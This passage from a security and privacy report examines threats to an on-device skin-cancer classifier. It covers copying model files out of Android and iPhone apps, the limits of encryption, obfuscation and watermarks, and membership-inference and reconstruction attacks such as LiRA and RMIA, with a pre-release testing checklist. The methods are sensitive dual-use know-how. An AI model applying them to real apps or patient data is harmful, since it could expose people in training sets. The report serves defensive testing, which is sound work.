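Two later results in the same survey matter for the skin cancer app. Model files for phones usually support only making predictions, not the calculations that reveal how to change an input. Researchers have built tools that convert these files into a form that does support those calculations, so the format is not a defence. Other researchers attacked iPhone apps by using the Android versions as stand-ins. If the company protects its model on iPhones but not on Android, attackers can probably use the Android version to attack the iPhone one.

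Attackers can also tamper with the app. They can modify the model so that it misbehaves when a certain pattern appears in the image, or rewrite a few selected weights so that it fails on chosen inputs and works normally on the rest. Without changing the model, they can alter the code that resizes and rotates the image before the model processes it.

These attacks are easier to prepare than to carry out. Huang and colleagues stress that having the model does not give an attacker control over what a user photographs or which app the user installs. To harm a user of the skin cancer app, the attacker would have to slip an altered picture into the app, persuade the user to install a doctored copy, or break into the phone. App stores and the device checks described above make a doctored copy harder to spread, and few people have a reason to falsify a stranger's mole check.

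The threat model changes if someone other than the user relies on the result. Suppose a clinic gives urgent appointments to anyone whose app predicts melanoma. The user then has a motive to cheat and full control over the input, so the input-level attacker, normally the least practical, becomes the most likely. The clinic could avoid this by having its staff examine the original photograph before offering an appointment.

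### Matching the NIST and MITRE categories

Standard categories make a threat model easier to compare with others and help reviewers notice gaps. NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), the document that contains the definitions above, numbers each kind of attack, and ATLAS does the same. The main threats to the skin-lesion app correspond to these entries:

| Threat | NIST category | ATLAS technique |
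|---|---|---|
| Copying the model file | Model Extraction (NISTAML.031) | AI Artifact Collection (AML.T0035), which leads to Full AI Model Access (AML.T0044) |
| Testing whether a photograph was in the training data | Membership Inference (NISTAML.033) | Infer Training Data Membership (AML.T0024.000) |
| Recreating a patient's photograph | Reconstruction (NISTAML.032) | Invert AI Model (AML.T0024.001) |
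| Estimating how many patients had melanoma | Property Inference (NISTAML.034) | Infer Training Data Membership (AML.T0024.000) |
| Preparing a misleading photograph | Evasion (NISTAML.022) | Craft Adversarial Data (AML.T0043) |
| Altering the model in the app | Model Poisoning (NISTAML.026) | Poison AI Model (AML.T0018.000) |
| Reading a user's photographs from the phone | None | Data from Local System (AML.T0037) |

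The ATLAS entries fit this threat imperfectly and could mislead a reviewer. ATLAS lists membership inference and reconstruction under theft through an "AI Inference API", the interface through which a server answers requests. A reviewer might therefore conclude that query limits will help, but the attacker has the file and doesn't need the interface. Listing Full AI Model Access alongside these entries makes that access clear. The name "Extract AI Model" (AML.T0024.002) is also misleading, because in ATLAS it means training an imitation on a model's answers, not copying the file.

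MITRE also rates each technique's maturity as feasible, demonstrated or realised. Membership inference and reconstruction are rated feasible, the lowest level, while collecting model files is rated realised, the highest. The low rating is a poor reason to put off the privacy tests. Attacks on an offline copy are hard to detect, so the absence of known incidents is weak evidence that nobody is trying them.

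Neither system covers everything in the table of attackers. NIST leaves attacks on the underlying platform to ordinary cybersecurity classifications, so the last row has no NIST category. For malicious apps and malware, the natural supplement is MITRE's ATT&CK, a catalogue of conventional attacks with a separate section on mobile devices. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2026), the current version, 20, was released in October and restores an entry on delivering malicious apps by "other means". A company should consider this entry if people might install counterfeit copies of its app from outside the official stores.

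These references go out of date. ATLAS moved to monthly releases in 2026 (MITRE, 2026), and the entries above come from release 2026.07. NIST has reported an error on the page of its index that lists the categories for predictive models such as this classifier. A threat model should therefore give each category's name and number, and record the release used.

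## Checking how easily the model can be copied out of the app

The threat model for the skin cancer app assumes that someone will copy the model file from their own phone. Since 2020, researchers have searched several hundred thousand apps for model files and tried to copy or reuse what they found. Many of the models had no protection.

### Android apps

In *Mind Your Weight(s)*, Sun, Sun and colleagues (2020) ran the first large study of how apps protect their models. They downloaded 46,753 Android apps from Google Play and two Chinese app stores. Their program unpacked each app, searched it for model files and the software that runs them, and identified 1,468 apps with models on the device. To detect encryption, it measured how random each file looked, because encrypted data looks more random than ordinary weights. By this test, 602 of the apps (41%) left their models unencrypted.

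On Google Play, only 26% of the apps with models encrypted them, compared with 59% and 66% in the Chinese stores. This may be partly because many Chinese apps used models from commercial suppliers such as SenseTime, which had a business to protect.

Nayan, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *All You Need to Know About On-Device ML Model Extraction*, later ran the same program on about 210,000 app packages from 2020 onward. They found 16,500 models, 49% of which had no protection. After removing duplicates, about 3,000 models remained, and 34% of those had no protection. They report that the unprotected share kept rising, even though developers had more warnings and more tools by then.

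*DeMistify* (Ren, Zuo and colleagues, 2024) tested whether an attacker could use a model without reading its weights. The study narrowed 427,471 popular free apps on Google Play in September 2021 to 1,511 with working machine-learning features. Its tool makes an app's own code run the model on any input the researcher chooses, and skips licence checks. The tool worked on 1,250 of the 1,511 apps (83%). This gives an attacker unlimited black-box access to the model, even if the app enforces a daily limit.

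### iPhone apps and Apple's own models

Hu, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *A First Look at On-device Models in iOS Apps*, collected 2,907 iPhone apps and found 1,883 working models in 334 of them. They deliberately included apps likely to contain models, so these figures don't show how common models are across the App Store.

The most common format was Apple's Core ML, and Hu and colleagues considered its weights hard for outsiders to read. But 62 of the Core ML models were identical to models in the Android versions of the same apps, which stored them in Google's open TF Lite format. An attacker could take those weights from the Android apps.

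*Harvesting Apple's Orchard* (Agyemang, Asante and colleagues, 2026), a newer study, casts doubt on the protection that Core ML gives. It examined 1,137 Core ML files that Apple ships with its operating systems. Many came from system software that Apple publishes for download, so getting them doesn't require breaking into a phone. The study found readable weights in 368 files (32%). The other files are not necessarily encrypted, because for compiled models the test recognised only weights stored as 32-bit numbers and could miss compressed ones.

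They also converted 155 compiled models into a form that standard tools can load and run. Many of the files were identical on iPhones, iPads and Apple TVs, so an attacker could take them from any of these devices.

These are small models for single tasks, such as filtering text messages or detecting the phrase that wakes Siri, and Apple may not consider them secret. Apple declined three reports from the researchers, about a crash and leaked internal names and storage paths, saying none crossed a security boundary. None of the reports was about the weights being readable.

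### Gemini Nano and other language models

Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models, hosts several files labelled as copies of Gemini Nano. One page, *GEMINI NANO EXTRACTED FROM CHROME CANARY VERSION 128.0.6557.0*, names a 2024 test version of Chrome as its source. It explains how to run the file with publicly available Google software, which suggests that the file doesn't need a key from Chrome.

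wave-on-discord's *gemini-nano* contains a 1.78 GB file, and dejanseo's *gemini_nano_v2 / weights.bin* a 3.17 GB one. Another user opened *gemini-nano-from-chrome* in January, apparently of 2026. The evidence that these files are genuine is mainly the uploaders' own labels, but the claim is easy to believe. Chrome downloads the model to desktop computers by default, according to Android Authority's *Google weighs in on Chrome's weights.bin controversy* (2026), so anyone with such a computer already has the file.

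Google has also shipped an unencrypted model in SafetyCore, an Android service that detects nudity in images so that Google Messages can blur them. *Breaking SafetyCore* (Guyomard, Mauvisseau and Paindavoine, 2025) reports finding the model on a Pixel 6.

Apple's on-device language model seems better protected. An article from RSA Conference says that, to its authors' knowledge, users and apps cannot read the model's weights directly, because the operating system runs the model and apps can only send it requests. This is weaker evidence than a serious attempt to copy the model would provide.

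There doesn't seem to be a large survey of apps that contain language models. Huang and colleagues note that security research on mobile AI has concentrated on image models. In late 2025, Wang and colleagues described how apps protect language models, relying on an earlier study of apps in general.

Many of these apps may contain little that needs protecting. Wu and colleagues report that developers increasingly build openly released models such as Llama, Qwen3 and Gemma into their apps. The mobile game in *Less Is More* (2026), for example, uses Gemma 4 E2B and a small Qwen3 model. Copying an unmodified open model out of an app gives an attacker nothing they couldn't download legally. But if the company has fine-tuned the model on private data, it should focus its checks on the fine-tuned weights or the adapter.

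### Why encrypting the file is not enough

Encryption scrambles a file so that only someone with the key can read it. It protects the model while the file is in the app store, being downloaded or in storage. But the phone needs the real weights to run the model, so the app must decrypt them first. Methods for computing on encrypted data exist, but Nayan and colleagues call them far from practical. Attackers can therefore copy the decrypted weights from memory on their own phones.

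Sun and colleagues tested model extraction on 82 apps and models that appeared to use encryption. They started the machine-learning feature in 29 cases and recovered the model in 18 of those, or 62% (the paper prints 66%). Because apps share models, the 18 successes affected 347 apps. One app had encrypted its models twice, and another had encrypted the code as well as the model, but the researchers recovered models from both apps.

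The key is another weak point, because an attacker can find it if it is stored in the app. If every phone has the same key, finding it once unlocks every copy of the model. Guyomard and colleagues explain that downloading the model each time without saving it doesn't solve the problem either, because the app still has to load it into memory.

Sun and colleagues contacted 12 major companies whose models had leaked, and five replied. One had not known that its model could leak. Two said they had no practical way to protect their models, and one of those two was waiting for hardware support. The main attempt to provide such protection is to isolate the running model in hardware, which a later section covers.

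Encryption is still worth having because it stops people from collecting models automatically from thousands of apps. Decrypting a small model is also fast. Nayan and colleagues decrypted a 1 MB model on a Pixel 6 in 0.02 seconds.

### What obfuscation hides

Obfuscation rewrites a model or an app to make it harder to understand without changing its results. A developer can replace layer names with meaningless ones, hide the weights inside custom operations, add layers that do nothing useful, or turn the model into program code so that there is no separate model file.

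A research tool called ModelObfuscator combines several of these methods. Huang and colleagues report that it slows the model by only about 1%, but increases memory use by about 20% and adds 3 to 60 MB to the app. The tool hinders someone who only reads the file, but later research showed that someone who watches the app run can still recover the model. *Model Exposure on One Device Endangers Others* (2026) adds that the tool also fails against analysis of the app's code.

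Its successor, DynaMO, alters the weights so that the correct values emerge only when certain operations run together. With this protection, an attack recovered 52.5% of the weights instead of 98.8%, but memory use rose by 28%. A company would still have to test whether the recovered weights reveal anything about its patients. The attacker can also still query the model.

Turning the model into program code has a similar weakness. Huang and colleagues describe REDLC, a tool that rebuilds trainable models from compiled programs, and *NeuroDeX* (2025) has the same goal.

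They also explain that obfuscation is hard to make secure because the app must still give the same predictions. The hidden pieces therefore have to combine into the original calculation whenever the model runs, and an attacker can observe that.

A related approach, MMGuard, ties the model to its app, so a copied model gives wrong answers without a key derived from the app's signature. It worked automatically on 37 of 43 apps and added an average of 449 milliseconds to start-up time. But the code that checks the key runs on the attacker's phone, where the attacker can study and change it.

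Quantisation doesn't hide the weights either. A common scheme stores each weight w as a whole number q, together with two values that many weights share, a scale s and a zero point z. Anyone with the file can reverse it:

w ≈ s × (q − z)

For example, with a scale of 0.01 and a zero point of 0, a weight of 0.4963 becomes the whole number 50, which converts back to 0.50. Guyomard and colleagues rebuilt a 32-bit version of the SafetyCore model this way and saw no significant difference in how it behaved.

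### How hard is copying in practice?

Huang and colleagues caution that stealing models remains "far from trivial", because developers may use their own encryption and unusual frameworks (the software that runs the model). The best evidence for this comes from Nayan and colleagues, who tried to recover 10 encrypted models from memory with Sun and colleagues' tool and recovered none completely. Sun and colleagues also failed on all three models they managed to start that used NCNN, a framework from the Chinese company Tencent.

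These failures are weak evidence that the models were well protected. Some apps required a phone number from a particular country or a local bank account, which the researchers did not have but a real customer would. The tool also recognised only certain model formats, and a skilled attacker could adapt it to recognise others. Sun and colleagues deliberately kept their methods simple and regarded their results as a lower bound.

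Ren and colleagues tested how well different kinds of storage prevent reuse:

| How the app stored its models | Apps tested | Apps whose models they could reuse |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, readable format | 401 | 274 (68%) |
| Custom format | 1,025 | 940 (92%) |
| Encrypted | 85 | 38 (45%) |

Custom formats gave no protection against reuse, because the app's own code can read them. They may still make it harder to obtain the weights, which this study did not try to do. Renaming the app's code didn't help either. The tool worked on 88% of the apps with renamed code and 76% of those without it.

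The difference between 45% and 68% suggests that encryption helped. But when Ren and colleagues looked into 50 of their failures, they mostly blamed the limits of their tools, so a better tool might have narrowed the gap. A recent review, *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (2026), reasonably concludes from this study that encryption and code obfuscation are insufficient against automated reuse.

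The reply is right about mass copying and casual attackers, and encryption and obfuscation may be enough for a company whose only concern is cheap imitations. But the reply is not a good reason to ship a model that reveals something about cancer patients, because a single successful copy is enough to expose them.

### What a watermark can prove

A watermark helps a company show that someone else's model is a copy of its own. The company changes some of the weights so that the model gives particular, unexpected answers to a set of secret inputs. If it later suspects that a rival's app uses a copy, it runs the secret inputs through that app and counts how many of the answers match.

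Suppose that the skin cancer company has 100 secret images, each with a chosen answer of "benign" or "melanoma", and that a rival's app gives the chosen answer for 80 of them. If an unrelated model had a 50% chance of matching each one independently, the probability of at least 80 matches would be:

P = Σ C(100, k) / 2^100, for k from 80 to 100 ≈ 0.0000000006

That is less than one in a billion. But models trained for the same task tend to make similar mistakes, so the company should first check how often unrelated classifiers match.

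*THEMIS* (2025) presents a tool that adds watermarks to models already in apps. Huang and colleagues report that it worked on 327 of 403 Google Play apps (81%). Without labelled data, it reduced accuracy by up to 12.76%, which would be unacceptable in a cancer app. A company that watermarks its own model has labelled data and can measure the loss before release.

A thief can also weaken the evidence by converting the model to another format or changing how the app handles inputs and outputs. A match doesn't show who copied the file or how, although putting a different watermark in each of versions A, B and C could show which version leaked.

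Watermarks don't protect the patients' privacy. They don't stop anyone from reading the weights, and they are useful only if the thief puts the model somewhere the company can test it. An insurer that privately uses a copy to check whether a claimant's photograph was in the training data would never be caught this way. Winning a court case against a rival can't undo what people have already learned about the patients.

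### What to check before release

A company can do most of these checks on its own app within a few days:

- Install the finished app from the store on Android and on an iPhone, use every AI feature once, and list all the model files, including any that the app downloads later. Do this for versions A, B and C.
- Try to open each file with the standard public tools for its format. If one opens, anybody can read it.
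- Find out where the decryption key comes from and whether all phones share it. A server can release the key only after the device checks described earlier, which at least keeps it out of the app package.
- Check whether the app ever saves a decrypted copy, and whether it erases the model from memory after use. Most of the models that Sun and colleagues recovered were still readable when the app had finished with them.
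- Read the text inside the file. Agyemang and colleagues found internal names in all 166 of Apple's models of one type. In the skin cancer model, similar notes could name the hospitals that supplied the photographs.
- Ask suppliers about any models they provided. Sun and colleagues found one encrypted model in 81 different apps, so a leak from any one of them would have exposed it in all.

The company should then pay an outside specialist to try to extract a working copy of the model and, separately, to try to run it as many times as they like through the app's own code. The specialist needs genuine accounts, so that a login screen doesn't end the test early, and should report how long each attempt took. Success within two days shows that the protection is weak. Even if the specialist fails after four weeks, the company should still test what the weights would reveal if they were public,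 because the failure shows only that four weeks was not enough for that person.

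## Measuring what the weights reveal about people in the training data

A company can measure what its weights reveal about people by attacking its own model. Reading the weights wouldn't show this, because each training record, such as a patient's photograph, changes millions of numbers only slightly. The usual attack is membership inference, a test of whether a given record was in the training data. The company knows which records were (members) and which were not (outsiders), so it can count how often the attack is right.

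### Why training records stand out

Training reduces the loss, a measure of how wrong the model is on the training examples. For a classifier, the usual loss on one example is:

loss = −log(p)

The loss is −ln(p), where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct label. A melanoma that the model recognises with 90% confidence has a loss of 0.105, and at 99.8% the loss is 0.002. Training lowers the loss on the patients' photographs in particular, so they tend to have lower losses than similar photographs of other people.

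The simplest attack guesses that a record was in the training data if the model's loss on it falls below a threshold. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, tried this on a classifier for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 small pictures. Given equal numbers of pictures from inside and outside the training data, the attack was right 60% of the time. But among the 1% of pictures with the lowest losses, where it should have been most reliable, only 48% were from the training data. Some pictures are easy to classify, so a model will do well on them whether or not it was trained on them.

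A better clue is that the loss is lower than it would have been without that record in the training data. This difference is largest for unusual records. When Carlini and colleagues added 1,000 odd pictures to the training set, such as mislabeled pictures or pictures from another collection, these were easier to detect than the ordinary ones. In the skin cancer app, the equivalent might be a patient with a rare lesion or a skin tone that few other patients in the dataset share. A company should therefore report results for such groups separately.

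### How LiRA and RMIA work

The attack that Carlini and colleagues developed, the Likelihood Ratio Attack (LiRA), estimates how the model would have treated a record with and without training on it. For the skin cancer app, it would work as follows:

1. The tester trains many shadow models, which imitate the real one, on random halves of a pool of photographs. Each photograph is in the training data of half the shadow models.
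2. For each photograph, the tester notes every shadow model's confidence p in the correct label and converts it to φ = log(p / (1 − p)). The converted values roughly follow a bell curve, which the raw confidences do not.
3. The tester fits one bell curve to the shadow models that trained on the photograph and another to those that did not.
4. The tester runs the photograph through the real model and works out how likely the resulting φ is under each curve.

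The likelihood ratio is the first likelihood divided by the second:

Λ = P(φ | trained on the photograph) / P(φ | not trained on it)

Suppose the real model is 99.8% confident, which gives a φ of 6.2. If the shadow models trained on the photograph average 6, the others average 2.2 (about 90% confidence), and both curves have a standard deviation of 1, the ratio is about 3,000, which is strong evidence of membership. For a textbook melanoma, the shadow models that were not trained on it might average 5.8 instead of 2.2. The ratio is then 1.06, so the same 99.8% confidence is almost no evidence of membership.

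LiRA's drawback is the time needed to train the shadow models. Carlini and colleagues used 256 for most datasets, although they found little benefit beyond 64. Their CIFAR models took six minutes each to train, so training 256 in sequence would take about 26 hours. If each model took a day, it would take more than eight months. A faster version of LiRA uses only shadow models trained without the record being tested, but it finds somewhat fewer members of the training set.

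Zarifzadeh, Liu and Shokri (2023), in *Low-Cost High-Power Membership Inference Attacks*, reduce the cost further with an attack called RMIA. It compares the tested record x with many other records z from the general population:

LR(x, z) = [P(x | model) / P(x)] / [P(z | model) / P(z)]

For a classifier, P(x | model) is the real model's confidence in the correct label, and P(x) is the average confidence of the shadow models. The ratio is high if the real model's confidence exceeds that average by a larger factor on x than on z. RMIA flags x as a member if the ratio is high enough for a large enough share of the other records. With only one or two shadow models, RMIA found two to four times as many members as earlier attacks at low false positive rates.

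Researchers disagree about whether RMIA or LiRA is the better attack when many shadow models are available. Zarifzadeh and colleagues report that RMIA performs better regardless of the number of shadow models. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (Jebreel, Sánchez and colleagues, 2026) cites a later comparison in which LiRA found substantially more members once it had more than 128 shadow models. A company that can train only a few shadow models should use RMIA. One that can train hundreds might as well run both attacks, since they can use the same shadow models.

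Either test needs photographs that the company kept out of training, from the same hospitals, cameras and years as the training photographs. Otherwise the attack may succeed by telling two hospitals apart, or fail for reasons unrelated to privacy. The company also needs many held-back photographs, because at a false positive rate of 0.1%, 1,000 of them produce only one false flag on average, which is too few for a reliable measurement. With 20,000 there would be about 20, give or take four or five.

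### Why average accuracy misleads

Many studies report accuracy, the share of correct guesses when half the candidates were in the training data. Carlini and colleagues illustrate the problem with this measure by comparing two attacks. One identifies 0.1% of users with certainty and guesses at random for the rest, while the other is right 50.05% of the time for every user. Both are 50.05% accurate, even though the first exposes real people and the second is useless.

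"Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles" recommends fixing a low false positive rate, such as 0.1%, and reporting the true positive rate, which is the share of members (examples in the training data) that the attack finds. At that rate, the simple loss attack found none of the CIFAR-10 members, and LiRA found 8.4%. The attacks' accuracies, 59.4% and 63.8%, largely hide this difference.

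*Revisiting Privacy Risks in Quantized Deep Neural Networks* (Fu, Li and Wang, 2026) gives a newer example, using CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 kinds of object. An older attack and RMIA had similar accuracy, at 85.2% and 87.1%. But at 1% false positives, the older attack found 0.74% of the members, which is worse than flagging at random, while RMIA found 51.8%. A supplier who reports that attacks on its model reach "only 60% accuracy" has therefore not shown that the model is safe.

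### What a flag means when members are rare

Even a strong attack produces many false positives if few of the candidates were in the training data. *Bits for Privacy* (Zhang, Qu and colleagues, 2025) reports a true positive rate of 37.65% at a false positive rate of 0.1% on an uncompressed CIFAR-100 classifier. Suppose an attack on the skin cancer model works equally well, and an insurer tries it on a million photographs from its files, 1,000 of which were in the training data. It would correctly flag about 377 of those 1,000 and wrongly flag 0.1% of the other 999,000, or 999 photographs. Only about 27% of the flags would be correct.

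The general formula, where π is the share of candidates who are members, is:

share of flags that are right = π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR)

TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. For a million candidates, it gives:

| Members among the candidates | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 188,250 | 500 | 99.7% |
| 10% | 37,650 | 900 | 97.7% |
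| 1% | 3,765 | 990 | 79.2% |
| 0.1% | 377 | 999 | 27.4% |
| 0.01% | 38 | 1,000 | 3.6% |

A patient in the fourth row could plausibly deny having been in the dataset, which is some protection, but the attack can still do harm. It narrows a million candidates to 1,376, each about 270 times as likely to be a member as a random candidate. An insurer could demand medical records from everyone on that list. This would also harm the 999 people flagged by mistake, whose data the company never had.

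Attackers may also start with better odds. Suppose an employer has photographs of ten employees and knows that one of them was a patient at a participating hospital and is in the dataset. The second row covers this case, and a flag there is almost certainly right. Attackers who need more certainty can raise the threshold and accept fewer flags. The company doesn't know who will attack or what they already know, so it should measure the true and false positive rates and work out the consequences for several values of π.

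### How much the result depends on training

On CIFAR-100 alone, published true positive rates at 0.1% false positives range from about 2% to almost 38% for uncompressed models. Much of the difference comes from how the researchers trained them. Jebreel and colleagues argue that earlier studies exaggerated the danger by attacking models that were overconfident on their training data. They repeated LiRA's original CIFAR-10 set-up, then added standard measures against overfitting (learning the training examples too closely), and finally started from a model that had already learned from a large public collection:

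| CIFAR-10 model | Accuracy on new pictures | Loss ratio | Members found at 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original set-up | 93.6% | 71.0 | 10.3% |
| With measures against overfitting | 94.1% | 1.9 | 2.7% |
| The same, starting from a public model | 97.0% | 1.4 | 0.5% |

The loss ratio is the average loss on new pictures divided by the average loss on training pictures. It takes minutes to compute and needs no shadow models, so a company can use it as an early warning. A low ratio is not enough to approve a release, because the averages could hide a few badly exposed patients.

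Jebreel and colleagues also found that outside attackers have trouble choosing a threshold, because they have to set it using their shadow models and it may not suit the real one. With the measures against overfitting, a threshold meant to give 0.001% false positives gave 0.033% on average, with wide variation. If 1% of the candidates were members, about two thirds of those flagged as members were correctly identified. This finding is a fair criticism of studies that set the threshold using the true membership labels. But a company testing its own model should probably still use them, to learn how bad an attack could be if the attacker chose the threshold well.

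When the researchers repeated the whole process with different random choices, the strictest thresholds flagged largely different records each time. Ranking the records by likelihood ratio gave more consistent results. A company therefore can't fix a leaky model by deleting the patient records that a single test flagged.

### Do the weights add anything to the outputs?

LiRA and RMIA need only the model's outputs. An attacker who has the model file can also use the weights. For example, they can calculate the gradient for a photograph, which describes how training on that photograph would change each weight. Gradients tend to be small for records the model has already learned.

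Fu and colleagues compared six black-box attacks with two white-box ones. The white-box attacks combined the model's confidence in the correct label with the size of the gradient in its last layer. The table gives the best result of each kind on uncompressed models:

| Dataset | Accuracy, black-box | Accuracy, white-box | Members found at 1% false positives, black-box | The same, white-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
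| CIFAR-100 (pictures) | 87.1% | 89.0% | 51.8% | 82.4% |
| CINIC-10 (pictures) | 77.8% | 79.0% | 7.8% | 10.1% |
| Texas (tabular records) | 72.9% | 78.9% | 10.8% | 14.1% |
| Location (tabular records) | 74.3% | 80.8% | 17.5% | 18.0% |

Using the weights improves attack accuracy most on Location and hardly at all on CIFAR-100. At a 1% false positive rate, however, the weights make almost no difference on Location, but on CIFAR-100 they raise the share of members found from about half to more than four fifths. The comparison doesn't include LiRA, which might have narrowed the gap on CIFAR-100 with enough shadow models, and 1% is a fairly lenient false positive rate. Still, a company that tested only the outputs of the CIFAR-100 model would have missed a large part of the risk.

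These results are awkward for a well-known theoretical argument. Sablayrolles, Douze and colleagues (2019), in *White-box vs Black-box*, set out to prove that an ideal attacker gains nothing from the weights. They assume that the probability of training ending at a particular set of weights depends only on the total loss over the training records:

P(weights) ∝ exp(−total loss / T)

T reflects how much randomness there is in training. To test one record, the attacker compares this probability with and without the record. The losses on all the other records cancel out, which leaves:

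score = (typical loss on the record in models that never saw it − observed loss) / T

The attacker can get the observed loss from the model's outputs and estimate the typical loss with shadow models. The weights appear nowhere else in the formula, so reading them doesn't help the attacker.

The proof is valid but rests on a doubtful assumption. Suri, Zhang and Evans point out in *Do Parameters Reveal More than Loss for Membership Inference?* (2024) that ordinary training moves the weights in steps of a fixed size and stops after a limited number of steps. Under assumptions closer to ordinary training, the probability also depends on gradients and on the curvature of the loss, meaning how sharply it rises as the weights change. An attacker needs the weights to calculate either.

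Suri and colleagues turned this into an attack that needs no shadow models. On Purchase-100, a set of shopping records, it identified 7.5% of members at a false positive rate of 0.1%, compared with 1.0% for LiRA. On two sets of simple images, the two attacks were about equal (0.5% against LiRA's 0.6%, and 0.9% against 0.6%). The networks were tiny, partly because the exact calculation uses a table with a row and a column for every weight, which would mean 25 trillion entries for a model with five million weights. An approximation that avoids the table worked just as well on these networks.

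The attacker also has to know every other record in the training data, and the attack works much less well without them. It is therefore unrealistic for most outsiders, but the company could run it because it has all the records.

Golbari, Wasserman and colleagues (2025), in *ImpMIA*, describe a white-box attack that an outsider could more easily use. It relies on a theoretical result that the final weights of some networks are approximately a weighted sum of gradients, one for each training record:

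weights ≈ λ₁g₁ + λ₂g₂ + … + λₙgₙ

The attacker calculates the gradient g for every candidate, then looks for the values of λ that best reproduce the weights. Candidates with a large λ were probably in the training set. The attacker doesn't need shadow models or knowledge of how the company trained the model, but does need a pool of candidates that includes much of the training set. A hospital employee with access to the full photo archive would have one. Golbari and colleagues report that the attack beats both LiRA-style and earlier white-box attacks when the attacker has only the weights and such a pool. If the pool covers as little as 10% of the training set, the attack is only competitive with them.

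*A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (2026) leaves out white-box attacks, partly on the grounds that real attackers usually have only black-box access. That isn't true when the model is on phones. A company that ships a model this way should run at least one strong white-box attack and one strong black-box attack, and judge the release by whichever shows more leakage.

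### Rebuilding training examples

Reconstruction is potentially worse than membership inference, because the attacker doesn't need to already have the patient's photograph. Several reconstruction attacks use the same kind of equation as ImpMIA, but treat the photographs as unknown too. The attacker starts with random images and adjusts them until their gradients add up to the weights.

Attackers can reconstruct training images from a model's weights, but so far mainly on a small scale. Golbari and colleagues note that earlier attacks recovered dozens of nearly perfect images, but only from simple networks with at most a few thousand training examples. *A Law of Data Reconstruction for Random Features (and Beyond)* (2025) extends reconstruction to deeper networks of a kind common in image recognition, and some of the reconstructed images look the same as the originals. But its experiments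 include training sets of only 10 or 100 examples, and the attacker also knows the last layer's weights from before training.

An outsider wouldn't normally know the starting weights of a model that a company trained from scratch. But if the company fine-tuned a public model, anyone can download the original and subtract its weights from those in the app. An adapter makes this even easier because it stores the change separately. *Efficient Techniques for Data Reconstruction, with Finite-Width Recovery Guarantees* (2026) presents a method for reconstructing training data from the change in the weights and the final model's gradients. The method assumes a particular loss and normalised data, so it might not work on a real app.

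Attackers may not always need the weights to recover training data. *Querying Kernel Methods Suffices for Reconstructing their Training Data* (2025) reconstructs training images using only queries to the model, but it does so for kernel methods, which are simpler than the neural networks in most apps.

None of this shows that someone could reconstruct photographs from a modern classifier trained on data from 50,000 patients. A model fine-tuned on data from 200 patients is closer to the cases where published attacks succeeded, so its developer should try to reconstruct the training photographs before release.

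### Memorised text in language models

Language models can reproduce passages from their training data. A tester can look for these passages by running membership inference on a large amount of generated text. Almost everything a model writes is new, so the false positive rate has to be extremely low. Zarifzadeh and colleagues designed RMIA partly for this use.

A company that knows its training data can check specific secrets instead. It gives the model the words that came before a patient's telephone number and reads off the probability of each correct digit. Suppose that the model writes one digit at a time and gives each of the ten correct digits a probability of 80%. The probability of the whole number is then:

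0.8^10 ≈ 11%

A random guess would be right once in 10 billion tries. Anyone with the model file can read the probabilities the model assigns, even if the app never displays the number. The company should also test some invented numbers, since a model may assign high probability to certain patterns without having memorised them. The company could also plant made-up secrets in the training data and look for them afterwards, but it has to decide on this before training.

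### Pre-training and fine-tuning

How much a language model's weights reveal about a record depends heavily on the stage of training that used it. Pre-training, the first and longest stage, uses an enormous collection of text, much of it from the web. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Multiplicity to Vulnerability*, cite several recent studies in which membership inference on large generative models performed close to random guessing. The usual explanation is that the model hardly overfits to any single passage because there is so much text and so little repetition.

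This is reassuring about a typical web page, but the average result can be near chance even if the model has memorised a few passages. A telephone number that appears on thousands of pages is likely to be among those memorised.

Fine-tuning is riskier than pretraining because the dataset is usually much smaller and may be repeated several times. Suppose a clinic fine-tunes Gemma 4 E2B on 5,000 doctors' letters and repeats each letter three times. Each letter then has far more influence on the final weights than a web page that appeared once among billions of others in the pretraining data.

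*The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (2025) tests several attacks on TÜLU, a family of openly downloadable models fine-tuned to follow instructions. Most of the attacks identified which texts were in the fine-tuning data with high accuracy. The study's own attack gives the model the start of a text, collects many continuations, and counts how many short runs of words they share with the real ending. It needs only the model's output text, yet it performed about as well as attacks that use the model's internal probabilities.

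Huang, Li and colleagues also applied membership inference to a fine-tuned version of Qwen3-1.7B, which is small enough to run on a phone. Neither study's membership results show how often small models repeat private text word for word, so a company has to measure that on its own model.

In the CIFAR-10 results, a classifier that started from a public model was safer than one trained from scratch on the same pictures. Fine-tuning a public model may well be the safer way to use a given set of private records, but it still puts those records at greater risk than the data used to train the public model.

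## Testing the compressed version instead of the original

Models compressed to 8-bit or 4-bit weights, the precisions that phones commonly use, usually leak roughly as much information about their training data as the originals do, even though compression discards detail from the weights. Pruning a model and then training it further on the same records can make it leak more. The company behind the skin cancer app therefore needs to test versions A, B and C separately.

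### Pruning and retraining

Duddu, Boutet and Shejwalkar (2020), in *Towards Privacy Aware Deep Learning for Embedded Systems*, measured the effects of pruning's two stages separately. Setting the smallest weights to zero left the model with less capacity to store details of individual records, so membership inference became less accurate, but so did the model's predictions. When they retrained the pruned model on the original data to restore its accuracy, the attack worked better than on the unpruned model. They suggest this happened because fewer weights had to hold the same information. Only very heavy pruning lowered the risk even after retraining, and it also lowered the model's accuracy. Their attack used only the model's highest confidence score, so it may have missed much of the leakage.

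Yuan and Zhang (2022), in *Membership Inference Attacks and Defenses in Neural Network Pruning*, tested 255 pruned models with 50% to 90% of the weights removed. In most settings, pruning widened the gap between the model's average confidence on training records and on new ones. It also widened the gap in sensitivity, or how much the output changes when the input changes slightly. At similar prediction accuracy, most pruned models were more exposed than the originals. The pruning method that leaked the least removed whole filters (groups of weights that work together), chosen by their size.

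The size of the increase is uncertain because the main comparison used a new, stronger attack on the pruned models and an older one on the originals. Yuan and Zhang also ran each experiment only once.

Engineers often prune in several rounds, with fine-tuning after each, because this preserves accuracy better. To remove a share v of the weights in r rounds, each round removes this share of those that remain:

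share per round = 1 − (1 − v)^(1/r)

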